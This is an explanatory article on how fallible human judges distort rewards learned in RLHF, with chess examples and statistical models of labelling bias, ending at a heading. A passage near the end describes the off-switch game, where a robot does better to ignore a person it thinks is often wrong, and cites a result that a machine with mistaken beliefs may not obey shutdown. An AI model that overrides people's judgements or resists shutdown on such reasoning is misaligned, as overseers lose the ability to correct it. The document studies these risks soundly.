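# Fallible human judges as a source of reward: how their errors distort what an AI learns, and how it can allow for them

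## How a person's judgement becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's opinions of its behaviour. People compare or score samples of that behaviour, a program learns to predict their verdicts, and the system is rewarded according to those predictions. Developers use the method where nobody can write down a formula for success, and it played a large part in turning language models into usable assistants such as ChatGPT. Because the system learns what looks good to people, it can also learn their mistakes. If a chess player marks a winning sacrifice as a blunder, for example, the system learns to avoid that sacrifice. Researchers have studied how such errors enter the reward, which of them grow during training, and how a learner can allow for them.

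### Agents, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the program being trained) observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, and training adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the expected return. Many set-ups also apply a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less than early ones.

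Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current version November 2026) illustrates this with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. Over many runs it settles on a policy of heating when the room is cold. If the room is within two degrees of the target for 40 steps out of 60, the undiscounted return is 40.

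The thermostat's reward fits on one line, but most tasks that people care about are harder to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. A person can sometimes demonstrate the task instead, but cannot easily show a machine with many joints and an inhuman shape how to move. The same person can usually recognise good movement on sight. Readers likewise have a view on which of two poems about a goldfish is better, even though there is no formula for it.

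A person cannot reward every action an agent takes, because training may require thousands of hours of experience. RLHF instead learns a reward model from a small number of human judgements and uses that model to reward the agent.

### The three steps of RLHF

The first step is to collect judgements. The judge, also called a rater, annotator or evaluator, is the person whose scores or choices serve as the training signal. With a language model, the judge typically reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. Judges can also give scores on a scale, but Christiano and colleagues found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, and comparisons remain the usual form.

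Next, developers fit a reward model, a program that predicts how a judge would choose. It is often a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for each answer. To connect those numbers to choices, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(judge chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, and β (beta) is the reliability parameter, which sets how strongly a difference in value affects the judge's choices. Suppose A has reward 2, B has reward 1, and beta is 1. The judge then picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. If beta is 3, the probability rises to 95%. If beta is zero, it is 50% whatever the rewards are, so the choices carry no information about value.

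Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the judge's choice. In the example with beta at 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge picks A and 1.31 if the judge picks B, so an unexpected choice changes the reward more than an expected one.

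The formula depends only on the difference in reward between the two options, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. Beta multiplies that difference, so doubling beta while halving every reward gives the same predictions. Most implementations therefore leave beta out, which amounts to fixing it at 1. This is harmless if beta is the same for every judge and question, but if some judges are more careful than others, or some questions are harder, a single fixed beta wrongly treats all judgements as equally informative.

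In the third step the policy trains against the reward model. A language model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. One answer normally counts as a whole run, so the return is that one score. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those the judges saw. (Papers tend to call the weight on this penalty beta as well, but it is unrelated to the judge's reliability.) Lambert reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for the final step.

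*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of that name, which keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption but does not train a separate reward model. It treats the change in an answer's probability from the starting model to the policy as that answer's reward, and adjusts the policy directly until these implied rewards fit the judges' choices.

### True value, apparent value and the label

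The formula gives each option a single number, but a real judgement involves more. An answer's true value is how good it is by the standard the judge would apply with full information and enough thought. Its apparent value is how good it seems to the judge when judging. The judge overestimates an answer if its apparent value is above its true value, and underestimates it if the apparent value is below. The label is what the judge records in the data, usually just "A" or "B".

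A label leaves out some of what the judge knows. Some early projects let judges mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one answer, but kept only the choice of answer for training. Lambert points out that the chosen answer may still be wrong, only less wrong than the other. Labels also vary between judges. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three language-model projects, between pairs of judges and between judges and researchers.

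The standard method links labels to value by assumption. In Casper and colleagues' formal account, the judge has desires that fit some reward function, and each label depends on the judge, the example and random noise. Rafailov and colleagues likewise assume that a hidden reward generates the choices. Treating the fitted reward as true value requires a further assumption, that the judge's choices depend only on true value and the kind of noise the formula describes. Apparent value then differs from true value only by random errors, which average out over enough comparisons. Without that further assumption, the reward model estimates apparent value or, in Casper and colleagues' terms, human approval rather than human benefit.

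A learned reward can rank a worse action above a better one. In a small example, action A is worth 1, and the judge always sees this. Action B is worth 10, but the judge recognises its merit in only 40% of examples and thinks it worthless in the other 60%. The judge therefore picks A in 60% of comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry fit with beta at 1 puts the reward of A about 0.4 above that of B (the logarithm of 60/40). This error is systematic, meaning that it consistently favours one side, so more labels of the same kind would make the estimate of the 60% more exact without correcting the ranking.

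### The 2017 experiments

People had trained agents on human scores before 2017, mostly on much simpler tasks. That year, Christiano and colleagues at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind made the approach work with large neural networks, and present practice developed from their procedure. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of video clips, each clip lasting one or two seconds. They chose the better clip, called the two equal, or said they could not compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out. They took three to five seconds per answer on average. The reward model predicted these choices by adding up its estimated reward over each clip and putting the two sums into the Bradley–Terry formula, with no explicit beta.

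The tasks were eight simulated robotics problems and seven Atari video games. Each had a true score, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure the result. On most of the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human labels came close to matching agents trained on the true score. The games were harder, but with 5,500 labels the agents learned substantially on most of them and matched or beat ordinary training on some. No one had a reward formula for backflips, but the team taught a simulated one-legged robot to do them with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

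In the study, the team repeated the runs with an artificial judge whose choices followed the true score exactly, which gave an early measure of how much human error hurts training. On most Atari games, agents trained on human labels did as well as agents trained on the same number of artificial labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer artificial labels. Christiano and colleagues suggested labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors and an uneven pace of labelling as possible causes, but the experiment does not separate them. On the game Qbert, agents trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing to watch. Human labels sometimes worked better than artificial ones. For example, a four-legged robot learned to walk faster from human labels, apparently because the team had told judges to prefer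 clips in which it stood upright.

The paper also contains an explicit assumption about error. Christiano and colleagues supposed that there was a 10% chance that the judge answers uniformly at random. Their reason was that the plain formula makes mistakes vanish as the gap in reward grows, whereas people press the wrong button now and then however obvious the answer is. The chance of choosing A becomes

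P = 0.05 + 0.9 × (the Bradley–Terry probability)

since half of the random answers fall on A by luck. For a reward gap of 1 this lowers the probability from 73% to 71%, which hardly matters. For a gap of 10 it makes a great difference. The plain formula treats a contrary label there as nearly impossible and charges the reward model a penalty of about 10, while the adjusted formula never goes above 95% and charges about 3. One slip can no longer drag the reward far.

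The team used the same 10% for every judge and every pair of clips, and did not test that figure in the experiments where they altered other parts of the method. It also covers only errors that are equally likely to favour either option. Under this model, a contractor who consistently misreads a certain kind of clip is indistinguishable from one with a different goal.

A second assumption is that judges compare clips by their total reward, and later evidence counts against it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2022 result by Knox and colleagues that differences in regret predict human choices better than differences in summed reward. Regret is how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available from the same position. Someone may well prefer a skilled recovery from a bad position to careless play from a good one, even if the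 careless clip collects more points.

### Where human judgement enters now

In early 2023, RLHF dominated interest in post-training, the work done on a language model after it has learned to predict text, but it is now one part among several. Lambert divides post-training into instruction tuning, where the model imitates example answers; preference tuning, which includes RLHF and direct preference optimisation; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code works. Much of the recent growth has been in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Human judges don't score these tasks, but many requests have no checkable answer, and training recipes often combine verifiable rewards with preference tuning. DeepSeek trained its R1 model at length on checkable reasoning problems, then finished with a stage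 that also used reward models for general preferences.

For tasks with no way to check the answer, AI judges (language models that compare or score answers) now supply many of the labels, largely because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while one from an AI judge costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but low in bias, while AI labels are consistent but share systematic faults. This only compares the two sources, so human errors may still not cancel out. The chip maker NVIDIA has trained models on a mix of human and AI labels, and Lambert expects projects that grow large to add human data eventually. The leading companies have not published the proportions used for their models.

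People also shape the AI judges themselves. In constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a language model applies them when it chooses between answers. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a more direct method, which trains AI judges on pairs of answers with a preference label and a person's explanation of the choice in a sentence or two. Human verdicts can also influence an AI judge less directly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the AI judges learn from the labels of another AI judge, which the experiment treats as the gold standard. Developers still commonly test an AI judge by its agreement with people, which makes fallible human labels the measure of success. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), a study of bias in such systems,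 treats that agreement as a noisy target because human labels reflect the biases of the people who wrote them.

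## Strong moves that look bad to the judge

Chess is a good place to look closely at a judge's errors, because true value has a clear meaning there. It is the chance of winning, and the best programs can estimate it far better than any person can. Take an invented position in which a player has three moves, and a judge scores each one by how likely it seems to win. (For simplicity there are no draws.)

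| Move | True chance of winning | Judge's score | Judge's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 0.55 | 0.55 | none |
| Queen sacrifice | 0.90 | 0.20 | underestimates by 0.70 |
| Showy capture | 0.30 | 0.70 | overestimates by 0.40 |

The judge sees that the sacrifice loses the queen and the capture wins a piece, but misses the attack that follows the sacrifice and the reply that punishes the capture. An agent that maximises the judge's score therefore plays the capture, and wins 30% of its games from this position when it could win 90%.

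Asking the judge to compare the moves would not help, because the judge ranks the capture above the quiet move and the quiet move above the sacrifice, which is the reverse of the true order.

Underestimation and overestimation harm the agent in different ways. Suppose the judge learns to score the capture correctly, at 0.30, but still undervalues the sacrifice. The agent then plays the quiet move and wins 55% of its games. It will never play the sacrifice, however long it trains, so the underestimate limits how good it can get. If the judge also overestimates the capture, the agent plays that instead and wins only 30% of its games, even though the judge scored the quiet move correctly. Training now rewards the agent for looking strong. This only happens when an overestimate gives a weak move the highest score. If the judge scored the sacrifice at its true value of 0.90, the agent would play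 it, and the inflated score for the capture would do no harm.

The true values in the table assume competent play afterwards. For a beginner who gives up the queen and then can't find the attack, the judge's 0.20 may be about right.

### Experts and strong moves

The best-known real case comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles. In the second game, which AlphaGo won, its move 37 was one that hardly any professional would have considered. Google, which owned DeepMind, put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis (2026), recalls that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. A viewer in the online discussion *what was so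 great about move 37* describes the commentator Michael Redmond putting the stone on the demonstration board and then moving it, as if the operator had misclicked.

Hassabis probably overstates the case when he calls the move decisive on the grounds that, about a hundred moves later, the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it. The main developer of KataGo, a later Go program, wrote in the same discussion that modern, stronger programs hardly change their evaluation of the position at move 37, and that other moves were about equally good. The figure of 1 in 10,000 measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. Still, the commentators mistook a sound move for an error, and an agent trained on their first reactions would have learned to avoid it. In this position that would have done the agent little harm, since it had other good moves.

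*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a more systematic test in chess, with four grandmasters who were all current or former world champions. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. The researchers looked for patterns in its internal activity that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept only patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. They used each remaining pattern, which they call a concept, to create a set of puzzles from positions where AlphaZero's preferred plan relies on that concept.

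Four grandmasters each tried puzzles on three or four concepts without help, studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Individually, they went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, from 4 of 12 to 7 of 12, from 3 of 12 to 5 of 12, and from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

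The gain is the weaker part of this evidence because there were four players and no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues note that the teaching may have primed the players to look for strange moves. The low starting score is more relevant here, but it doesn't show how often grandmasters miss strong moves in ordinary play, because the researchers picked hard positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

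A grandmaster who fails to find a move might still recognise its strength when somebody else plays it, and RLHF relies on people being better at recognising good answers than at producing them. But *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that the players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and still rejected it, so in those cases they had thought of the right move but undervalued it.

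In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero's plan puts the bishop on the same square one move later, after attacking with it and provoking Black to advance a pawn. The detour looks pointless, but a few moves later White gives up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth six, and stands better because the advanced pawn has weakened Black's king. Without that pawn move, White would be losing. A judge who looks only a move or two ahead can't tell which version is better. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have fixed expectations about which ideas matter in a position, and several of AlphaZero's plans break the usual rules about material and king safety.

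Those rules may also describe the strongest play less well than they describe ordinary good play. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a neural network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human ideas such as control of the centre in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play.

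In written commentary, chess players also use two exclamation marks, meaning "brilliant", for moves that turn out much better than they look. Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, collected 820 moves that Lichess users had marked this way. They ran two programs on each position, Leela Chess Zero, which is among the strongest in the world, and Maia, which learned from human games and plays at a modest level. Each program searched first 10 positions, then 100, and so on up to 100,000.

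After the shortest search, Leela Chess Zero tended to rate the brilliant moves below other moves that users had marked, but with more search it rated the brilliant moves above the others. Maia rated the brilliant moves very low at first and never rated them as highly as Leela Chess Zero did. Zaidi and Guerzhoy then trained a network to predict which moves people call brilliant, and it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they replaced Maia's estimate of a move with the lowest possible value, the network's score for "brilliant" rose by only 0.026 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

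So the link between looking bad and seeming brilliant is real but small, at least by that measure. Maia is only a stand-in for a human judge, since nobody recorded what people first thought of these moves. A strong move that every annotator overlooked got no exclamation marks, so the collection can't show how many such moves people miss. Still, the annotators could look at the rest of the game, and they admired moves that someone judging at a glance would have marked down. The same person might well score a sacrifice differently before and after seeing what it led to.

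Evidence about overestimated moves is thinner. Schut and colleagues describe a position where they believe most players would capture with a rook to press an attack on the enemy king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board, and they judge that no other plan keeps White's advantage. The rook capture is a milder version of the showy capture, but they did not measure how many players would choose it.

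### Judging the move or judging the game

Self-play rewarded AlphaGo for winning games, so it did not learn to play move 37 from anyone's opinion of the move. According to Hassabis, the program first learned from games between human experts and then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, while training reinforced the strategies that won. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play.

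This seems to make a large difference to which moves a program will consider. KataGo's developer reports that a recent version gives move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search, whereas Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. The two numbers come from different programs and training methods, so they are only loosely comparable. But a program that only imitated people would almost never have tried the move.

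The same thing happens in the invented position if the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Over many games, the sacrifice gets an average reward of 0.90 and the capture gets 0.30. The judge's opinion of each move no longer affects the reward, so the judge only has to know who won.

Learning from results is slow, however, because one win or loss is the only feedback on every move in the game, including the winner's bad moves. Even with everything else held equal, telling the sacrifice and the quiet move apart takes roughly a dozen games with each, if the gap in results is to be twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation). Telling a move worth 0.55 from one worth 0.50 takes about 800 games with each. A judge could give an opinion on either pair in a few seconds. An agent that cannot yet carry out the attack will also lose with the sacrifice at first, and may stop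 playing it before learning to attack well enough to profit from it.

Chess programs can judge moves by the results of games. A game ends within a few hundred moves, the rules settle who won, losing harms no one, and a computer can quickly play another. Judging by results replaces a systematic error with a random one, which a chess program can easily average out by playing more games.

In most tasks for which developers collect human judgements, answers are harder to test than chess moves. Someone who follows a pension plan learns how good it was only after thirty years, and even then sees just one outcome, which depends a lot on luck. A doctor cannot try a treatment on the same patient a thousand times and count the successes. An essay or a piece of advice may have no outcome that everyone interprets the same way, so a fallible person has to judge the outcome too. Schut and colleagues chose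 chess partly because ideas are easier to test there than at the frontiers of science or medicine.

In RLHF for language models, the judge reads a complete answer, but that answer is often closer to a move than to a finished game. A patient might read advice about a medicine, find it clear and reassuring, and score it highly. Whether the advice was good depends on what happens after the patient acts on it, and by then training has already used the score. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments were in a similar position, since they saw only a second or two of each robot's behaviour. Where no program can check the result, the learner has to learn from judgements that people make too early.

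### Why a losing move does not show a wish to lose

Lee Sedol lost four of his five games against AlphaGo, so some of his moves must have contributed to those losses. He was trying to win when he made them, but he could not see where they led.

A learner that ignores the limits of the judge's understanding can badly misread what the judge wants. In the invented position, the judge ranks the capture first, the quiet move second and the sacrifice last. A judge who saw everything and wanted to lose would give the same ranking, so a learner that assumes the judge sees everything has to conclude that the judge wants to lose. To conclude correctly that the judge wants to win, the learner must allow for how little of the position the judge understood.

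In *Human Compatible* (2019), as Rohin Shah summarises it, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what these are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. The proposal depends on a sound way to infer preferences from behaviour. Russell told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that this could be very hard, because people's behaviour is so far from rational. Nobody can work out which action now will lead to the best outcome in the distant future. People instead set rough long-term goals, break them into nearer ones, and focus mostly on what is immediately in front of them.

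The argument applies to approval as well as to action. A low score for the queen sacrifice depends on both what the judge wants and what the judge can see in the position. Another judge who sees everything in the position might give the same score because they dislike giving up a queen.

### Copying the verdict or inferring the aim

A learner can copy the judge's scores, so that success means agreeing with the judge. A learner that does this perfectly will play the capture. Or it can treat the scores as evidence of what the judge is trying to achieve and pursue that aim, even when this leads to moves the judge would mark down. Ordinary RLHF is closer to copying, since it allows only for errors that average out.

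To see how inference could work, suppose the learner has two hypotheses about the judge. One is that the judge likes capturing pieces and hates to lose the queen. The other is that the judge wants to win but sees only two moves ahead. Both fit the scores in the table. They come apart over a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate on the next move. A judge who simply hates to lose the queen would still object, while a short-sighted judge who wants to win would approve. If the judge does approve of quick sacrifices and marks down only the slow ones, the learner has reason to think that the aim is to win, and that the low scores come from limited foresight. (Turning such patterns into probabilities takes an explicit model of how the judge reasons.)

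Inferring the judge's aim also requires more work from the learner. Once it knows that the judge wants to win, it still has to discover that the sacrifice wins. In chess it can do this by search and self-play. In a task where the learner can't predict the consequences any better than the judge can, knowing the judge's aim improves its choices much less.

Some experiments with robots show that a learner can outdo the people it learns from. The standard tool is inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell developed in the late 1990s. It infers the reward that would explain a person's actions. Scott Niekum and colleagues at the University of Texas gave a robot demonstrations ranked from worse to better. Niekum told Quanta Magazine that their algorithm finds what becomes more common as the demonstrations improve and infers the person's goal from it. The robot can then extend that pattern beyond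 the best demonstration and perform the task far better than the demonstrators.

The method can learn from unskilled demonstrators, but it relies on an accurate ranking. If a judge ranked chess games by how good each move looked, the games near the top of the list might contain more captures, and the algorithm might extrapolate that pattern by capturing even more often. Correcting for the judge's own mistakes requires a separate method.

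The learner can also become too ready to decide that the judge is wrong. The off-switch game, a small model from Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, illustrates this risk. In Quanta Magazine's version, a robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman named Harriet. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with an average of +10. It can book the room, do nothing, which is worth 0, or ask her first.

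Suppose every value in that range is equally likely. If Harriet always answers correctly, the robot books only when the value is positive, and asking is worth 18 on average. If she instead gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the booking is worth, the average value of asking falls to 18 − 26e. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, so the robot does better to ignore Harriet once she is wrong more than about 31% of the time.

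Allowing for Harriet's errors helps her if the robot's estimate of her error rate is right. If the estimate is too high, the robot overrides good judgements while believing that it is helping. Rohin Shah describes a related result by Ryan Carey, who showed that a machine with mistaken beliefs about what a person wants may no longer obey an instruction to shut down. In chess, a learner that overrules the judge and plays the sacrifice soon finds out from the result whether it was right, but in tasks where the result comes late or never, the learner and the judge may not find out in time.

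## Which of the judge's errors more data cannot remove

A chess program can check a judge's opinion by playing the game out. When nobody can check the result, developers can still collect more judgements, which is enough to correct some errors. Other errors stay the same size however many judgements developers collect, and the reward model learns them as if they were part of the answer's value.

### Random and systematic error

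Random errors, such as pressing the wrong button, have no consistent direction, while systematic errors skew judgments the same way each time. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) illustrates systematic error with a language model annotator that scores everything higher than people do or keeps misclassifying certain topics.

If two answers are equally good, unbiased judges would choose each one half the time. Chance typically moves the observed share by about 5 percentage points with 100 labels, and by half a point with 10,000. If a fifth of the labels come from judges under strain, and strain makes a judge 15 points more likely to choose the more comforting answer, that answer's share rises from 50% to 53%. With 100 labels, this rise could easily be chance, but with 10,000 it is six times the typical chance fluctuation, and the reward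 model learns a gap of about 0.12 between the two equally good answers.

These figures are illustrative and come from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). They hypothesise that poor working conditions shift what judges prefer, but have no measurements yet from judges who label data for RLHF. They also calculate that if 1,000 judges work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the workforce gives only as much information as about 48 independent judges. The correlation doesn't shift the average, but it makes the average much less certain than it would be if the judges were independent. Judges can also share mistakes because they share instructions. Casper and colleagues mention that annotators who have to choose text that meets certain constraints may come to prefer evasive answers.

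Random errors weaken the signal but tend to leave the order intact. If half of all labels are coin tosses, a 90% preference appears as 70% in the data. The learned reward gap between the two answers shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85, but the better answer still gets the higher reward. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an experiment with graded labels in which a reward model scored 80% on one benchmark when a quarter of its training labels were random, 76% when half were, 72% when three quarters were, and 53%, close to guessing, when all were. Shifting the grades uniformly made almost no difference.

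*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) seems to find the opposite. It describes a program that predicts people's ratings from the scores of several AI judges. Random noise of up to three points harmed the predictions less than consistent errors did, whether annotators rated up to two points too high or too low or squeezed their ratings into part of the scale. With half of the ratings distorted in either of these consistent ways, the program explained less than 40% of the variation. The results probably differ because the programs had different tasks. A reward model only has to score the better answer higher, so a uniform shift cancels, whereas a program that predicts the ratings themselves will reproduce the shift.

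### When comparisons cancel a bias

The same reasoning partly explains the appeal of comparisons. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a common model of numerical scores, in which a rating is the true value plus the judge's bias plus random noise. Suppose a strict judge takes two points off everything. If the strict judge rates the good answers and a lenient judge rates the poor ones, the pooled ratings can rank the poor answers higher. If the strict judge instead compares a good answer with a poor one, both lose two points and the choice stays the same.

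This only works if the bias is the same for both options, which it wasn't for the chess judge, who undervalued one move and overvalued another. Ji and colleagues point out that a bias that differs between actions can cause a worse action to be rated above the best one, and then no number of ratings will identify the best action.

They consider this unrealistic and study a milder bias, which distorts the size of differences but never their order. In their example, true values run from 0 to 1 and the judge's average rating is the square of the true value. Two poor actions worth 0.1 and 0.2 get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, so a gap of 0.10 shrinks to 0.03. The learner can still find the best action, but in the worst case its expected loss falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of ratings, so halving the loss takes 16 times as many ratings. With comparisons that follow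 the Bradley–Terry model, the loss falls in inverse proportion to the square root, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

But the Bradley–Terry model assumes that comparisons are unbiased. When Ji and colleagues gave the comparisons the same bias as the ratings, the advantage disappeared. In a problem with two actions, ratings needed fewer samples than comparisons whenever the variance of the rating noise was 4 or less. That limit is generous, since it allows noise with a standard deviation twice the width of the whole scale. They conclude that comparisons work well in practice because people are less biased when comparing than when rating, but they infer this from the success of the trained systems and did not measure it in judges.

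### Close pairs and hidden differences

If judges split almost evenly between two answers, a Bradley–Terry fit gives the answers almost equal rewards. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, argues that an even split can have another cause, which is that the judges did not notice an important difference. The model behind this argument is

log odds of choosing A over B = default tendency + β × (true value of A − true value of B)

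The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing B. Zero means an even split, and a positive number means judges favour A. The default tendency covers anything that draws judges to one option regardless of its value, such as its position on the screen or a familiar format. The reliability parameter β works as in the Bradley–Terry formula, except that it can differ between comparisons.

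The idea comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the effort of finding out more. In that theory, β is 1 divided by the effort of getting information, so it is low where checking is laborious. Xing presents the formula as a simplified model motivated by the theory, not strictly derived from it.

Suppose a judge compares two good recipes for the same soup. The true gap is 0.2 and β is 1, so the log odds are 0.2 and the judge picks the better recipe 55% of the time. The judge then compares two pieces of medical advice written in the same calm prose, one of which gives a dangerous dose. The true gap is 4, but the dose is hard to check and β is only 0.05, so the log odds are again 0.2 and the judge is right 55% of the time. In Xing's terms, the recipes are "hard because close" and the medical advice is "hard because hidden".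 A standard fit gives both pairs a gap of 0.2, so the reward model treats the dangerous dose as a slight flaw. More labels would only make the estimate of 55% more precise.

This also complicates the usual way of checking judges. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that disagreement over a close pair reveals little about a judge's quality, while an unexpected choice between two options far apart in value is strong evidence of an error. This holds if the true gap is known. But if the gap is estimated from people's choices, the two pieces of medical advice look like a close pair, and the judge's mistakes about them look harmless.

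A default tendency can distort the learned reward without leaving any statistical sign of error. Suppose judges favour tidy formatting, which adds 0.8 to the log odds that they choose a tidy answer over an untidy one. If the untidy answer is better by 1 and β is 0.5, its log odds of being chosen are 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so judges choose it only 43% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce these choices exactly by adding a formatting bonus to each tidy answer's score, but it then ranks the worse answer higher.

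Xing proves more generally that, given suitable default tendencies, any set of true values is compatible with the same choices. Even if every default tendency is zero, the choices determine only the product of β and the value gap, so a small gap that judges see clearly and a large gap that they barely notice can produce the same data.

### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

When β varies, a reward model can rank answers wrongly even though most judges get every comparison right. Xing shows this with three answers, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. There are no default tendencies, and e is a small positive number.

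| Comparison | True gap | β | Log odds of the judges' choices | Log odds after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | e | e | −2e/3 |
| A over C | 2 | e/2 | e | 8e/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 5e | 5e | 10e/3 |

C might be the same answer as B with one sentence made worse, so the difference is easy to spot. A might be organised quite differently, so its advantages over both take longer to see.

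If each answer has a single score, the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. The judges' choices would require this sum to be 6e, but the log odds for A over C are only e. No set of scores can fit all three comparisons, and the fit has to compromise. For small e, a Bradley–Terry fit amounts to choosing the scores that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the observed and fitted log odds. Fixing C at 0 and seeing each pair equally often gives two equations:

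2A − B = 2e

2B − A = 4e

The solution is A = 8e/3 and B = 10e/3. It spreads the discrepancy of 5e evenly over the three comparisons, 5e/3 to each, which is enough to reverse A's narrow lead over B.

The same reversal occurs at realistic sizes. If e is 0.4, judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. The exact fit scores B above A, at about 1.11 to 0.98. *Differential Voting* (2026) helps to explain why. For a single pair, the Bradley–Terry fit always ranks the majority's choice higher, but across several options it behaves like a Borda count, which ranks options by their total support against all the others. B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%, because B beats C so often.

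More labels with the same mix of pairs would not change this result, but a different mix would. For small e, A returns to the top if developers show judges the pair A and B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. So the learned ranking depends partly on which comparisons the developers collected. If β were equally low for every pair, all the log odds would shrink in proportion and the order would not change.

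### What inattention costs

A judge who has no default tendency and the same low β everywhere makes only random errors, so enough labels will eventually reveal which answer is better. But it may take a great many. Suppose a learner wants to know which of two answers is better, knows that the value gap is d, and accepts a probability a of getting it wrong. Xing proves that the number of labels n must satisfy

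n ≥ 2(1 − 2a)² / (βd × tanh(βd/2))

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which nearly equals its input when the input is small. For a value gap of 1 and a 5% chance of error, the learner needs at least 4 labels if β is 1, at least 325 if β is 0.1, and more than 32,000 if β is 0.01. When β is small, dividing it by ten multiplies the minimum by about a hundred.

These are minimums for any method. A simple majority vote needs 11 labels in the first case and about 1,080 in the second. A few careful judgements can be worth more than hundreds of quick ones. Xing also proves a related limit for learners that choose each question based on earlier answers, so choosing questions well doesn't get around the problem unless it also gets judges to notice more.

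Measuring β directly requires a task with a known true gap. Xing uses an existing perception experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Individual values of β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, so the same gap influenced some people's choices six times as strongly as others'. The choices carried almost no information about the size of the gap, but the response times carried some, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. It is less clear whether response times would also expose a hidden difference, because the bars were in plain view, whereas a judge who never suspects that a dose is wrong may answer quickly.

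### The test on Chatbot Arena

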